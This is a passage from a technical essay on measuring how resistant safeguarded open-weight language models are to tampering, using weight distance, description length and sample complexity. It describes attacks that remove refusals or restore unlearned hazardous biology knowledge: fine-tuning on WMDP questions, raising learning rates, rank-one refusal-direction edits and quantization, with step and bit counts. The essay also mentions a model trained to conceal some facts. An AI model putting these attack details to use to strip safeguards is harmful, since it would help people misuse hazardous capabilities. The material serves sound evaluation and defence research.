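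Even the true distance to the nearest harmful model would not show how much training it takes to reach that model. With Adam, the most common optimizer, a step typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate. If every step moved each weight in the same direction, 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ could move each weight by 0.005. In a model with 14 billion weights, this adds up to a distance of about 590, more than the 443 by which FRP had moved the Qwen model. Real steps partly cancel out, but a distance of a few hundred may still be within reach of a short, ordinary run.

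### Whether capable models always lie close by

Rosati and colleagues chose to raise curvature partly because they had rejected distance as a basis for defence, arguing that fine-tuning normally starts close to its target. They add that earlier attempts to increase the distance by training against the harmful data had not worked. GradDiff, which trains this way, was among the defences that failed quickly at the higher rates in their sweep.

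Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved a network from the original, while Rosati and colleagues are concerned with how far the attacker then has to move it to reach any good solution. Despite the apparent contradiction, both can be right if unlearning moves a model far from the original but leaves it near a different capable model.

How likely that is probably depends on what the model has to forget. The CIFAR-10 networks had memorised 500 unusual pictures one by one, with little help from the rest of their training data. Perhaps only a few settings of the weights label all of those pictures correctly. A language model learns hazardous biology together with ordinary biology, from many overlapping texts, so many more settings may give it the same ability. The weak correlations that Chen and colleagues found for language models fit this explanation, although TOFU tests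 knowledge of invented facts, not skills.

Research on ordinary fine-tuning gives Rosati and colleagues more support. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models by adding one vector to the activations in each layer, the same for every input. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights, reached 74.5%, but on one of the models it needed about 200 times as many trained numbers. The models must already have held most of what the tasks required.

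Arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, were harder. Gröger and colleagues also split LoRA's changes into a part common to all inputs and a part that varied with the input. The common part alone kept 92% of the gain for rules the model could already follow, and 74% for rules it had to learn. None of these experiments involved a safeguard, but they suggest that the argument of Rosati and colleagues applies better to eliciting a capability than to teaching one.

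### Density of capable models near the weights

If capable models surround the defended weights, it may be more useful to ask how common they are than how far away the nearest one is. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define solution density as the probability that random noise improves a model's score *s* by at least a margin *m*:

*δ*(*m*) = Pr[*s*(*w* + *ε*) ≥ *s*(*w*) + *m*],

where every component of *ε* is random with the same spread, 0.005 in their measurements. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size. Most of the improved copies were specialists that did better on some tasks and worse on others.

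Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They generate up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, test each on a small set of problems, keep the best 50 and combine their answers by vote. The method mostly matched or beat standard methods that take hundreds of steps. For a three-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, 19.0 points of the final accuracy came from answers that the original model had got right but formatted wrongly, and another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

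"Near" here means that each weight changes very little, even though the total L2 distance can be large. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, noise of this size covers an L2 distance of about 170, which is further than any unlearning method in the table above moved a model of about that size. For the same change per weight, L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a given distance represents a smaller change per weight in a larger model.

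A high density of harmful, usable models around the safeguarded weights would be direct evidence that an attack takes little compute. If one noisy copy in a thousand is harmful and usable, an attacker needs about a thousand tries on average. But a low density would not show that an attack is difficult. Gan and Isola note that good solutions are extremely rare around untrained networks, and gradient descent still finds them.

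A low density of unsafe models around a model's weights can be misleading, because fine-tuning may still reach one easily. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added random changes to the weights of four open-weight chat models. Each model kept refusing harmful requests within a region around its original weights, which the paper calls a safety basin, and abruptly stopped refusing outside it. But the paper also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples broke Llama 2's refusals. The formal definition of a safety basin in *AsFT* (2025) requires safety only along randomly chosen directions, so a model can meet it even if fine-tuning in another direction would break its refusals.

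In a space with this many dimensions, random directions almost never resemble the one an attacker wants. A formula from Peng and colleagues implies that only about one part in 100,000 of a random step in a seven-billion-parameter model lies along any particular direction. A tester could sample thousands of harmless neighbours and never come near a harmful one that training reaches in a few steps. Peng and colleagues also propose the average safety within the basin as a predictor of risk from fine-tuning. This average may help compare models under ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not limit what an attacker who chooses the direction can reach.

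The noisy copies may also not be experts at all. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They added a fixed random preference for some tokens over others to the model's output scores, then selected and voted as before. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. Much of the improvement may therefore come from varied answers, selection and voting. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that capable models are dense near pretrained weights, but the gains do not require it. Nobody has yet measured the density of harmful models around a defended one.

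### Corrected distances

One technical answer to some of these objections is to treat all weights that compute the same function as a single point and take the smallest distance between any two versions. This would put (2, 3) and (2000, 0.003) at distance zero, as it should, but it would also put models that compute different functions too close together. For example, the weights (6000, 0.001) multiply the input by 6 and (6000, 0.001167) by about 7, yet they are less than 0.0002 apart. Increasing the first weight makes the distance between the two functions as small as one likes.

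A better rule is to convert both models to a standard form before measuring the distance between them. For the two-weight model, the standard form could make both weights equal, so that multiplying by 6 becomes (2.449, 2.449) and multiplying by 7 becomes (2.646, 2.646). The distance is then 0.28, however the developer wrote the weights. A full version would also have to match reordered internal units and remove added layers that cancel out. Peng and colleagues make a simpler correction by scaling their random changes to the size of each layer's weights. FRAG makes no such correction and starts from the raw difference between two sets of weights.

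Alternatively, testers can ignore the weights and compare what two models do, for instance by averaging the difference between their next-token probabilities over a set of texts. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction for unlearning in *Unrolling SGD*. They favour the L2 distance to a model retrained without the data, but note that even two runs on the same data from the same starting point can end at different weights. A distance between functions avoids that problem, and it doesn't change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the model's outputs the same. But it measures how well a safeguard works before anyone tampers with it. A model that refuses and a copy with its refusals removed behave very differently on harmful requests, so the distance between them is large even when a single edit that takes little compute turns the first into the second.

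Plain weight distance is still useful in narrower cases. It can help compare unlearning methods on the same network if none of them adds noise or rescales the weights. The size of individual weight changes also matters because quantization can undo small ones. Siddiqui and colleagues found that quantization did not make their image classifiers recover forgotten pictures, and suggested that unlearning changes each weight much less in large language models.

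A short distance is a reason to look for an easy way back, but doesn't prove there is one. Chen and colleagues' reference model was only 3.3 from a model that knew the forgotten answers, yet a pass of training that included those answers recovered almost nothing. An attacker has to know which way to move in a space of more than a billion dimensions, and none of these distances measures how much information that takes.

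## Description length as the measure

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a harmful model to someone who already has the defended weights. Unlike weight distance, it measures the knowledge an attacker has to bring from outside the published model.

### The shortest program

Let *P* be a program that reads the defended weights *w* and outputs a model, and let len(*P*) be its length in bits. With *H* for the harmful set, the description length is

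*K*(*H* | *w*) = min { len(*P*) : *P*(*w*) ∈ *H* }.

If a model refuses harmful requests but still has the knowledge needed to answer them, a prompt or a small edit may be enough to elicit it, and *K* is small. If the model never had the knowledge, the program has to contain it, perhaps as compressed training text, and *K* is larger.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines almost the same quantity for ordinary tasks. Its "task complexity" is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, and it compares programs that can read a model's weights with programs that cannot. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. The paper suggests using this difference to judge open-weight releases, because a small difference for an unsafe task would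 mean that the weights make the task little easier. But the difference could not be estimated, since nobody knows how to find the shortest program that works without a model.

Description length puts prompts, edits and training data on a single scale. It is also hard to inflate by rescaling the weights, because undoing a simple rescaling adds very little to the program's length.

No algorithm can compute this minimum in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires showing that every shorter one fails. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell them apart. Researchers can only find a program *P* that works and measure its length, which gives the upper bound *K*(*H* | *w*) ≤ len(*P*).

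### Counting the reachable models

It is easy to count the programs. There is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so the number of programs with at most *B* bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>*B*</sup> = 2<sup>*B*+1</sup> − 1.

Each program produces at most one model from a given *w*, if any random choices come from a seed inside the program. An attacker with *B* bits of information can therefore reach at most 2<sup>*B*+1</sup> − 1 models. For 1,600 bits, that is about 10<sup>482</sup>, a tiny share of the 2<sup>112,000,000,000</sup> possible settings of seven billion 16-bit weights, a number with more than 33 billion digits.

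The bound limits how many models an attacker can reach, but not which ones, so harmful models may still be among them. If programs picked weights at random, 10<sup>482</sup> tries would probably not produce a single working language model, but real attacks start from a model that already works and change it for a purpose. For example, rounding all the weights to lower precision takes very little code, and in one unlearned model it brought back most of the forgotten knowledge. The bound is more useful if the attacker has to supply something random, such as the key to a locked capability.

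*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a paper on how much structure a computer with limited resources can find in data, describes a further obstacle. Nearly all bit strings have no description much shorter than themselves, but by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, every formal proof system has a constant *L* such that it cannot prove, for any particular string, that the shortest program that prints it is longer than *L* bits. If it could, a program shorter than *L* bits could search the proofs until it found such a string and print it, contradicting the proof. On typical machines, *L* is often no more than a few thousand bits.

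The same argument holds when the programs can read *w*. Even if a particular harmful model needs a million extra bits, nobody can expect to prove it without limiting how long the programs may run.

### How few numbers are enough

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gave an early sign of how short these programs can be. It tied refusal to one direction in a model's activations. The corresponding change to each affected weight matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the direction has 4,096 components, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. That is 8 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

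*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how many parameters a developer has to train to bring out a capability. The researchers trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across several kinds of task and model families, a logistic curve described how the share of the gap recovered grew with the number of parameters trained.

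At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits (200 bytes), and 10,000 take up 20 kilobytes. The program also has to specify which parameters to change. In a model with seven billion parameters, listing 100 positions would add about 3,300 bits, but because the positions were random, the program can regenerate them from a short seed. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) shows how much this saves in a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. Storing the random map between the trained numbers and the network's weights took 45.41 megabytes. Regenerating it from a seed cut the saved file to 0.01 megabytes, with about the same accuracy (90.2% compared with 89.8%).

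In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. They adjusted a small set of numbers that control changes throughout the network along directions taken from the model's own weights. Training 13 of these numbers, which take up 208 bits, raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%.

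Some of that gain may come from the format of the answers. In another comparison in the same paper, with a baseline taken from a different group's evaluation, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version scored 91.8%. But the average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning. The 13 parameters, which take up 208 bits not counting the code that applies them, therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

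Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come close to their best performance, and Morris and colleagues expect that models with a trillion parameters may need only a handful for many tasks. If safeguards behave the same way, removing them may take a shorter description as models grow. But the evidence covers only mathematics, and none of the models had a safeguard designed to resist the change. Llama models also needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

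### The shortest known programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of whole programs, counting the Python script and any data it used but not standard software libraries. They worked with three open models that had gone through only the first stage of pretraining. For each task they tried three kinds of short program, which held a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or the weights of a small adapter.

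Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the BLEU score of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4. Much of the length of such programs is ordinary code, since the scripts alone took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits.

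Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. A single description length would hide this, because the number of bits needed depends on the score that counts as success. A defended model could be a few thousand bits away from answering half the questions on a hazardous topic and millions away from answering nearly all of them. Since the definition of the harmful set depends on a threshold, testers should report the description length at several thresholds.

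The team also measured the effect of post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained seven-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, extra bits beyond about 10,000 made little difference to the score. Some of this change occurred because the post-training data included the GSM8K training examples.

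A developer who adds a safeguard wants hazardous tasks that once required only a short program to require a long one. A low benchmark score cannot confirm that this has happened. The pretrained Olmo3-32B scored below 30% on mathematics, yet a program of about half a kilobyte could raise its score to 72%.

### Counting bits during training

Prequential coding is a way to count bits for fine-tuning without writing out a program. It relies on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives an answer probability *p*, an ideal code can transmit that answer in −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer with probability one half takes one bit and an answer with probability one eighth takes three. This length is also the model's loss on the answer, measured in bits.

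*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same starting model, training algorithm and list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She uses the model's current predictions to encode the first answer and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on it in the same way. She encodes the second answer with the updated model, and they continue until Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice, without her having to send the weights.

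Write *w*<sub>*i*</sub> for the weights after *i* examples and ℓ(*w*<sub>*i*−1</sub>; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) for the loss on answer *y*<sub>*i*</sub> to question *x*<sub>*i*</sub> just before training on it. Alice's whole message has the length

MDL = Σ<sub>*i*=1…*n*</sub> ℓ(*w*<sub>*i*−1</sub>; *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>).

The letters stand for minimum description length, although the sum is the minimum only for this particular way of training. Some of the message is detail that will never help with another question. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the same number of new answers would still cost after training. With *L*<sub>test</sub>(*w*\*) for the average loss of the final model on new examples, the excess description length is

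EDL = MDL − *n* · *L*<sub>test</sub>(*w*\*).

Suppose Alice sends four answers.

| Answer | Probability the model gave it | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.5 |

The message is 5.8 bits long. If the final model has an average loss of 0.4 bits on new questions, encoding four new answers would take 1.6 bits, so the excess description length is 5.8 − 1.6 = 4.2 bits. This estimates how much generally useful information the model learned.

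An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve. If that loss were 0.3 bits here, the surplus would be 5.8 − 1.2 = 4.6 bits. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss of a real language model, but a tester can compute the excess from an ordinary training log and a test set.

The subtraction matters when answers are random. If the answers to 100 four-option questions are random, each takes about two bits to encode and the message is 200 bits long. The final model may have memorised all of them, but 100 new random answers would also take 200 bits, so subtracting that leaves an excess of zero. A single answer can also carry a lot of information. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, that answer takes ten bits to encode, and it may determine which of many possible rules the model should follow from then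 on.

### Elicitation and teaching in bits

Researchers developed excess description length to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one. *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, found that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

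As the training set grows, each additional example contributes less to elicitation than the one before. In teaching, the contribution per example can rise at first, because a task may have many parts and the model can't generalise until it has been trained on most of them. If a task has 100 equally common parts, it takes about 520 random examples on average to cover every part.

Donoway and colleagues report experiments on Llama and Qwen models that support this picture. In one, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, which cut the information it later needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They also found that small adapters began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess description length per trained parameter in elicitation, and above one bit in teaching. Counting 16 bits for every trained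 parameter, as in the conversion above, therefore probably overstates how much information elicitation puts into those parameters.

To test a safeguard, a tester could fine-tune an unlearned model on the hazardous subject and track how many bits it takes to relearn it. If a few bits restore most of the lost performance, the knowledge was still there, even if the model scored poorly before fine-tuning. If relearning takes about as many bits as teaching the subject to a model that never learned it, that supports the developer's claim to have removed the knowledge.

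A developer who filters out documents on dangerous pathogens will usually keep ordinary virology and genetics. That material may make the hazardous subject easier to teach the model, as the other notation did for the target task in the multiplication experiment. An attacker would still have to teach the model something, but perhaps much less than the amount of removed text suggests. Filtering is likely to work best for knowledge that a model cannot work out from the remaining documents.

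### The compression account of fragile alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use compression to explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training so easily. They call a model elastic if a simple operation and a dataset much smaller than the one used for alignment can bring it close to its earlier behaviour. This amounts to claiming that a short program can return the model to its state before safety training.

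They treat a language model as a compressor of all its training data. Let |*D*₁| be the size of the pretraining data and |*D*₂| the size of the alignment data. Under their assumptions, a small amount of additional data makes the model worse at compressing both sets, but the loss on the alignment data grows faster by a factor of about

|*D*₁| / |*D*₂|.

If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the alignment data, further training damages alignment roughly a million times as fast as it damages what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end and pulled with the same force, where the softer spring stretches more.

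The theorem assumes that the frequencies of different responses follow a power law, and Ji and colleagues name this as its main limitation. The theorem also describes a model trained on all the datasets together. A real attacker fine-tunes after alignment and does not reuse the pretraining data, so the factor is not a forecast for any particular attack.

Their experiments give some direct evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared when the task was to write positive film reviews, so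 it is not specific to safety.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 compared with 0.1721). They conclude that models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they move to later behaviour. But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict. Excess description length would have helped here, because it subtracts the loss that remains after training.

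The compression account fits the finding that elicitation takes few bits, and it gives a reason to expect the problem to grow with pretraining. But it does not supply a description length for any model, because Ji and colleagues measured losses and safety scores, not the number of bits needed to return a model to its earlier behavior.

### Short programs that are hard to run or to find

Description length alone ignores compute, and this can make it meaningless. Suppose the harmful set consists of all models that pass a certain finite test. A program could go through every possible setting of the weights, give each one the test and output the first that passes. This program would be only slightly longer than the test, and it would work equally well for every defended model because it never uses the defended weights. No computer could finish the search, so the measure needs a limit on running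 time, which turns it into time-bounded complexity.

A program that runs quickly may still be impossible to find, for example if it contains a secret key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* discusses a related case, the pseudorandom generators used in cryptography, which quickly turn a short seed into a long string. Cryptographers believe that without the seed, no feasible computation can distinguish the string from a truly random one.

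Ordinary training shows a milder version of this. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers, accuracy reached 91% with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, but only 83% with supervised training, which showed the model worked solutions. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, so a tester who tried only supervised training would have greatly overestimated the description length.

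They suggest that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details, which the model cannot distinguish from the relevant ones. A reward indicates only whether an answer was right, which is at most one bit per attempt. The model attempted each of the 7,500 training problems four times in each of three passes, so the search used up to 90,000 bits of reward to find a 208-bit change.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the final program, not the search that found it. This understates the information and compute that the first attacker needs.

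### Dependence on the training recipe

Excess description length avoids some of these problems because it comes from an actual training run, but for the same reason it depends on how the model was trained. Donoway and colleagues state as a formal property that the same starting model and data can give different values under different training algorithms. They regard this as a strength, since algorithms differ in how well they extract information, and advise testers to keep the algorithm fixed in comparisons.

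An attacker will not keep the learning rate fixed. Suppose the rate in the four-answer example is much lower, so that the losses are 3, 2.6, 2.3 and 2.0 bits and the final test loss is 1.9. The message is now 9.9 bits long, but the excess is only 9.9 − 4 × 1.9 = 2.3 bits, about half the earlier value. If training had no effect at all, the excess would be zero. A low excess can therefore mean that the model needed very little information or that it learned very little, and only the change in performance distinguishes the two. For example, the excess would probably be close to zero for the runs in which TAR's biology safeguard held at the lowest learning rate, even though higher rates broke it.

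Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use a model with a single weight to separate information from training speed. The weight is also the model's prediction, and it starts at zero. The model trains on one harmful example, whose answer is +1 or −1, and on many safe examples, whose answer is 0. Wherever the harmful example comes in the sequence, the final weight has the same sign as the harmful answer, so it always contains one bit of information about that answer. But each safe example after the harmful one shrinks the weight towards zero.

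Suppose the learning rate is 0.9 in the original training and 0.1 in the attack, and the attack succeeds when half the squared error falls to 0.001. The attack then takes 8 steps if the harmful example came last and 30 if several safe examples followed it. An attacker who knows to look at the sign needs no training in either case, so the description length is equally small for both models. The second model is no more secure than the first, even though the attack takes more steps.

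Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also construct a model that contains no information about the harmful answers but learns them in one gradient step. The attacker has to supply the missing bits, but a single step can deliver them all. A safeguard that removes information can therefore raise the description length without making the attack slow, so a developer who wants to claim both effects needs separate evidence for each.

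### Answers without questions

In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob already has the questions and the training algorithm, but an attacker starts with neither. A program that reproduces the training run has to contain the code, settings, questions and answers. In the example, the answers take the full 5.8 bits, not just the 4.2 bits that the model absorbs. Excess description length measures what the model learned, which can be far less than what the attacker has to supply, so it is not an upper bound on description length.

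The attack that broke TAR's biology safeguard used about 400 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For a model that assigns equal probability to every option, the answers contain about 800 bits. If each question and its options came to 300 characters, and a good language model compressed them to one bit per character, the questions would add about 120,000 bits, or 150 times as much. This difference matters little in practice when anyone can download the questions, but it matters for a subject on which nobody has published a training set.

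## The number of examples needed as the measure

An attacker who has downloaded a defended model, rented a processor and copied some standard training code may still have nothing to train it on. Sample complexity measures this part of the budget. It is the number of training examples a model needs to reach a given level of performance. For relearning, let *A* be a training procedure and *S* the score on questions that were not among the examples. The sample complexity of reaching score *s* from weights *w* is

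*n*<sub>A</sub>(*w*, *s*) = min { *n* : training *w* with *A* on *n* examples gives *S* ≥ *s* on average }.

An attacker can choose *A*, so the count that matters for resistance is the lowest that any affordable procedure achieves.

The count is hard to interpret by itself. If a model answers virology questions well after 500 examples, the examples may have brought out knowledge already in the weights, or they may have taught the model the subject. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) considered the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with such tests.

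### A model that never saw the data

The natural baseline is a model of the same design, trained in the same way on everything except the removed data. With *w*<sub>never</sub> for its weights, a defended model meets the never-trained standard if

*n*(*w*, *s*) ≥ *n*(*w*<sub>never</sub>, *s*),

where each side uses the procedure that works best for that model. Both models learn from the same examples. If the defended model needs fewer of them, it must have had a head start from something in its weights. Suppose the never-trained model needs 5,000 examples and the defended model needs 50. Most of the knowledge was then still there, and the safeguard had only suppressed it. If both need 5,000, the attacker gains nothing from the fact that the developer once trained on the data.

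Relearning faster than the baseline is good evidence that knowledge remains, but relearning at the same speed is weaker evidence that it has gone. A safeguard such as SpecDef slows all training and leaves the knowledge in place, so it could make a model look as if it had never seen the data. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made image generators forget a class of images, then compared how fast they relearned it with how fast models retrained without that class learned it. On photographs of faces, the unlearned model was faster, so its weights still encoded the class. On handwritten digits, it was slower, which they took as a sign of success. However, missing knowledge could make a model as slow as the baseline but wouldn't make it slower, so part of the delay probably came from the state in which unlearning had left the weights.

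For language models, the baseline is expensive because it requires repeating the pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining runs under a contract worth $476,000, and their models had only 6.9 billion parameters.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger found a way to avoid the retraining. Their attacker trains the unlearned model on some of the removed facts, and they then test it on others that cannot be guessed from the first group. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. If a model had never learned the second group, its accuracy on those facts would stay close to chance however many facts from the first group it was trained on, so the testers know the baseline in advance. If accuracy on the second group rises well above chance, the answers must have been in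 the weights.

They define complete removal with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the weights after the original training and *U* the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0.

Had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

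The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the MMLU exam, WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed, and random birthdays for invented people. The model already knew much of the first three sets from pretraining, and the team taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They divided each set into five groups of 157 facts, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They compared three unlearning methods: RMU, training against the facts, and training on wrong answers. They limited how strongly they unlearned so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

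Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. In one test with RMU, they unlearned the dates so aggressively that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but retraining still restored most of the dates.

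For the birthdays, the recovery rate was again high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. Guessing among four options would give a rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so these two methods may have removed almost all of that knowledge. An early draft reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, the team found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Most of the recovery disappeared once they replaced the duplicates.

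Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge more superficially than pretraining does, in a way that is easier to reverse. If they are right, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

Their test can also miss hidden knowledge if a model conceals each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. They tried to create such a case by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test worked in this case. But the test cannot be applied to skills such as programming, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others.

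Later researchers studied whole subjects instead of separate facts, and for a whole subject the baseline has to be an actual model. Siddiqui and colleagues used a retrained network as the baseline for their image classifiers, which recovered forgotten pictures that the retrained network did not.

### Deep Ignorance and the 126 steps

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on text filtered to contain very little about a hazardous subject. To build the filter's list of suspect words, they had a large language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 biology papers and kept 6,178 of the terms. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The strictly filtered model is therefore close to one never trained on the subject, though its training text probably still contained a little relevant material.

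*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. An attacker can therefore sometimes recover suppressed knowledge without any relevant examples.

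Rosati and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in their learning-rate sweep, and the result seems to contradict this. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the model's score on WMDP biology rose only from 40.8% to 47.6% in 510 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the highest rate they tested, it passed 60% after about 126 steps. At six questions per step and roughly 75 tokens per question, that is about 760 questions, or 57,000 tokens, which is about one five-thousandth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used.

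The two attacks differed in several ways.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biology papers | WMDP biology questions |
| Examples per step | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Steps | 10,000 | Up to 510 |
| Test | Two stricter versions of WMDP biology | 255 ordinary WMDP biology questions |
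| Score before attack | About 35% and 24% | 40.8% |
| Point of comparison | The unfiltered model | A score of 60% |

The starting score explains little of the difference. TAR had to gain 31 points to reach 60%, compared with 19 for the filtered model, but got there in about half as many steps at the same learning rate. The filtered model started higher in the sweep mostly because the questions were easier, since O'Brien and colleagues also measured it at 39.9% on the full WMDP biology set.

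The threshold doesn't explain the small count either. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set before any attack, so reaching 60% was harder than matching that model. A lower threshold would have made the count even smaller.

The learning rate matters, because tripling it turned a failed attack into a quick success. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between those two, and nobody has reported the same attack with papers at 3 × 10⁻⁵. But their attack ran for about 80 times as many steps at two thirds of that rate, and each step covered far more text, so the rate alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

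Most of the difference probably comes from the data and the test. Rosati and colleagues trained the model on questions from the same exam they used to score it, and some of that exam's questions overlap. Deeb and Roger considered the original WMDP unsuitable for their test because several questions can depend on the same piece of information. To be cautious, they kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, although they say most of the discarded questions were not real duplicates.

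Models can also answer some questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues counted 405 of these among the 1,273 biology questions. If the attack had taught the filtered model to get all 405 right and had taught it nothing else, the model would still have scored 34.7% on the other 868, for a total of 55.5%. The attacked model averaged 61.8%, so known shortcuts cannot explain the whole gain if the 255 test questions were a typical mixture. But a score of 44% on the other 868 would have made up the difference, and the unfiltered model scored 43.2% on them before any attack. The filtered model may therefore have gained as little as nine points on these questions, which are better tests of knowledge.

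General practice with multiple-choice questions is not enough to produce this result. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a less strictly filtered one on nearly 100,000 exam questions from other sources, after removing any that touched on the hazardous subject. Both models gained only about two points on the stricter questions.

The sweep did not include the unfiltered model, so we cannot tell from it how much filtering raised the count. The undefended Llama model passed 60% in 10 steps, but it is a different and more capable model. The later experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues is a better comparison because it gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same training on exam questions, starting from their released weights. The filtered model then scored about 15 points lower on new questions. Filtering made the exam harder to relearn, but by much less than 10,000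 steps would suggest. Measuring how much biology the filtered model learns from a few hundred questions would require training both versions on them and using the stricter tests.

### Other ways to leave the knowledge out

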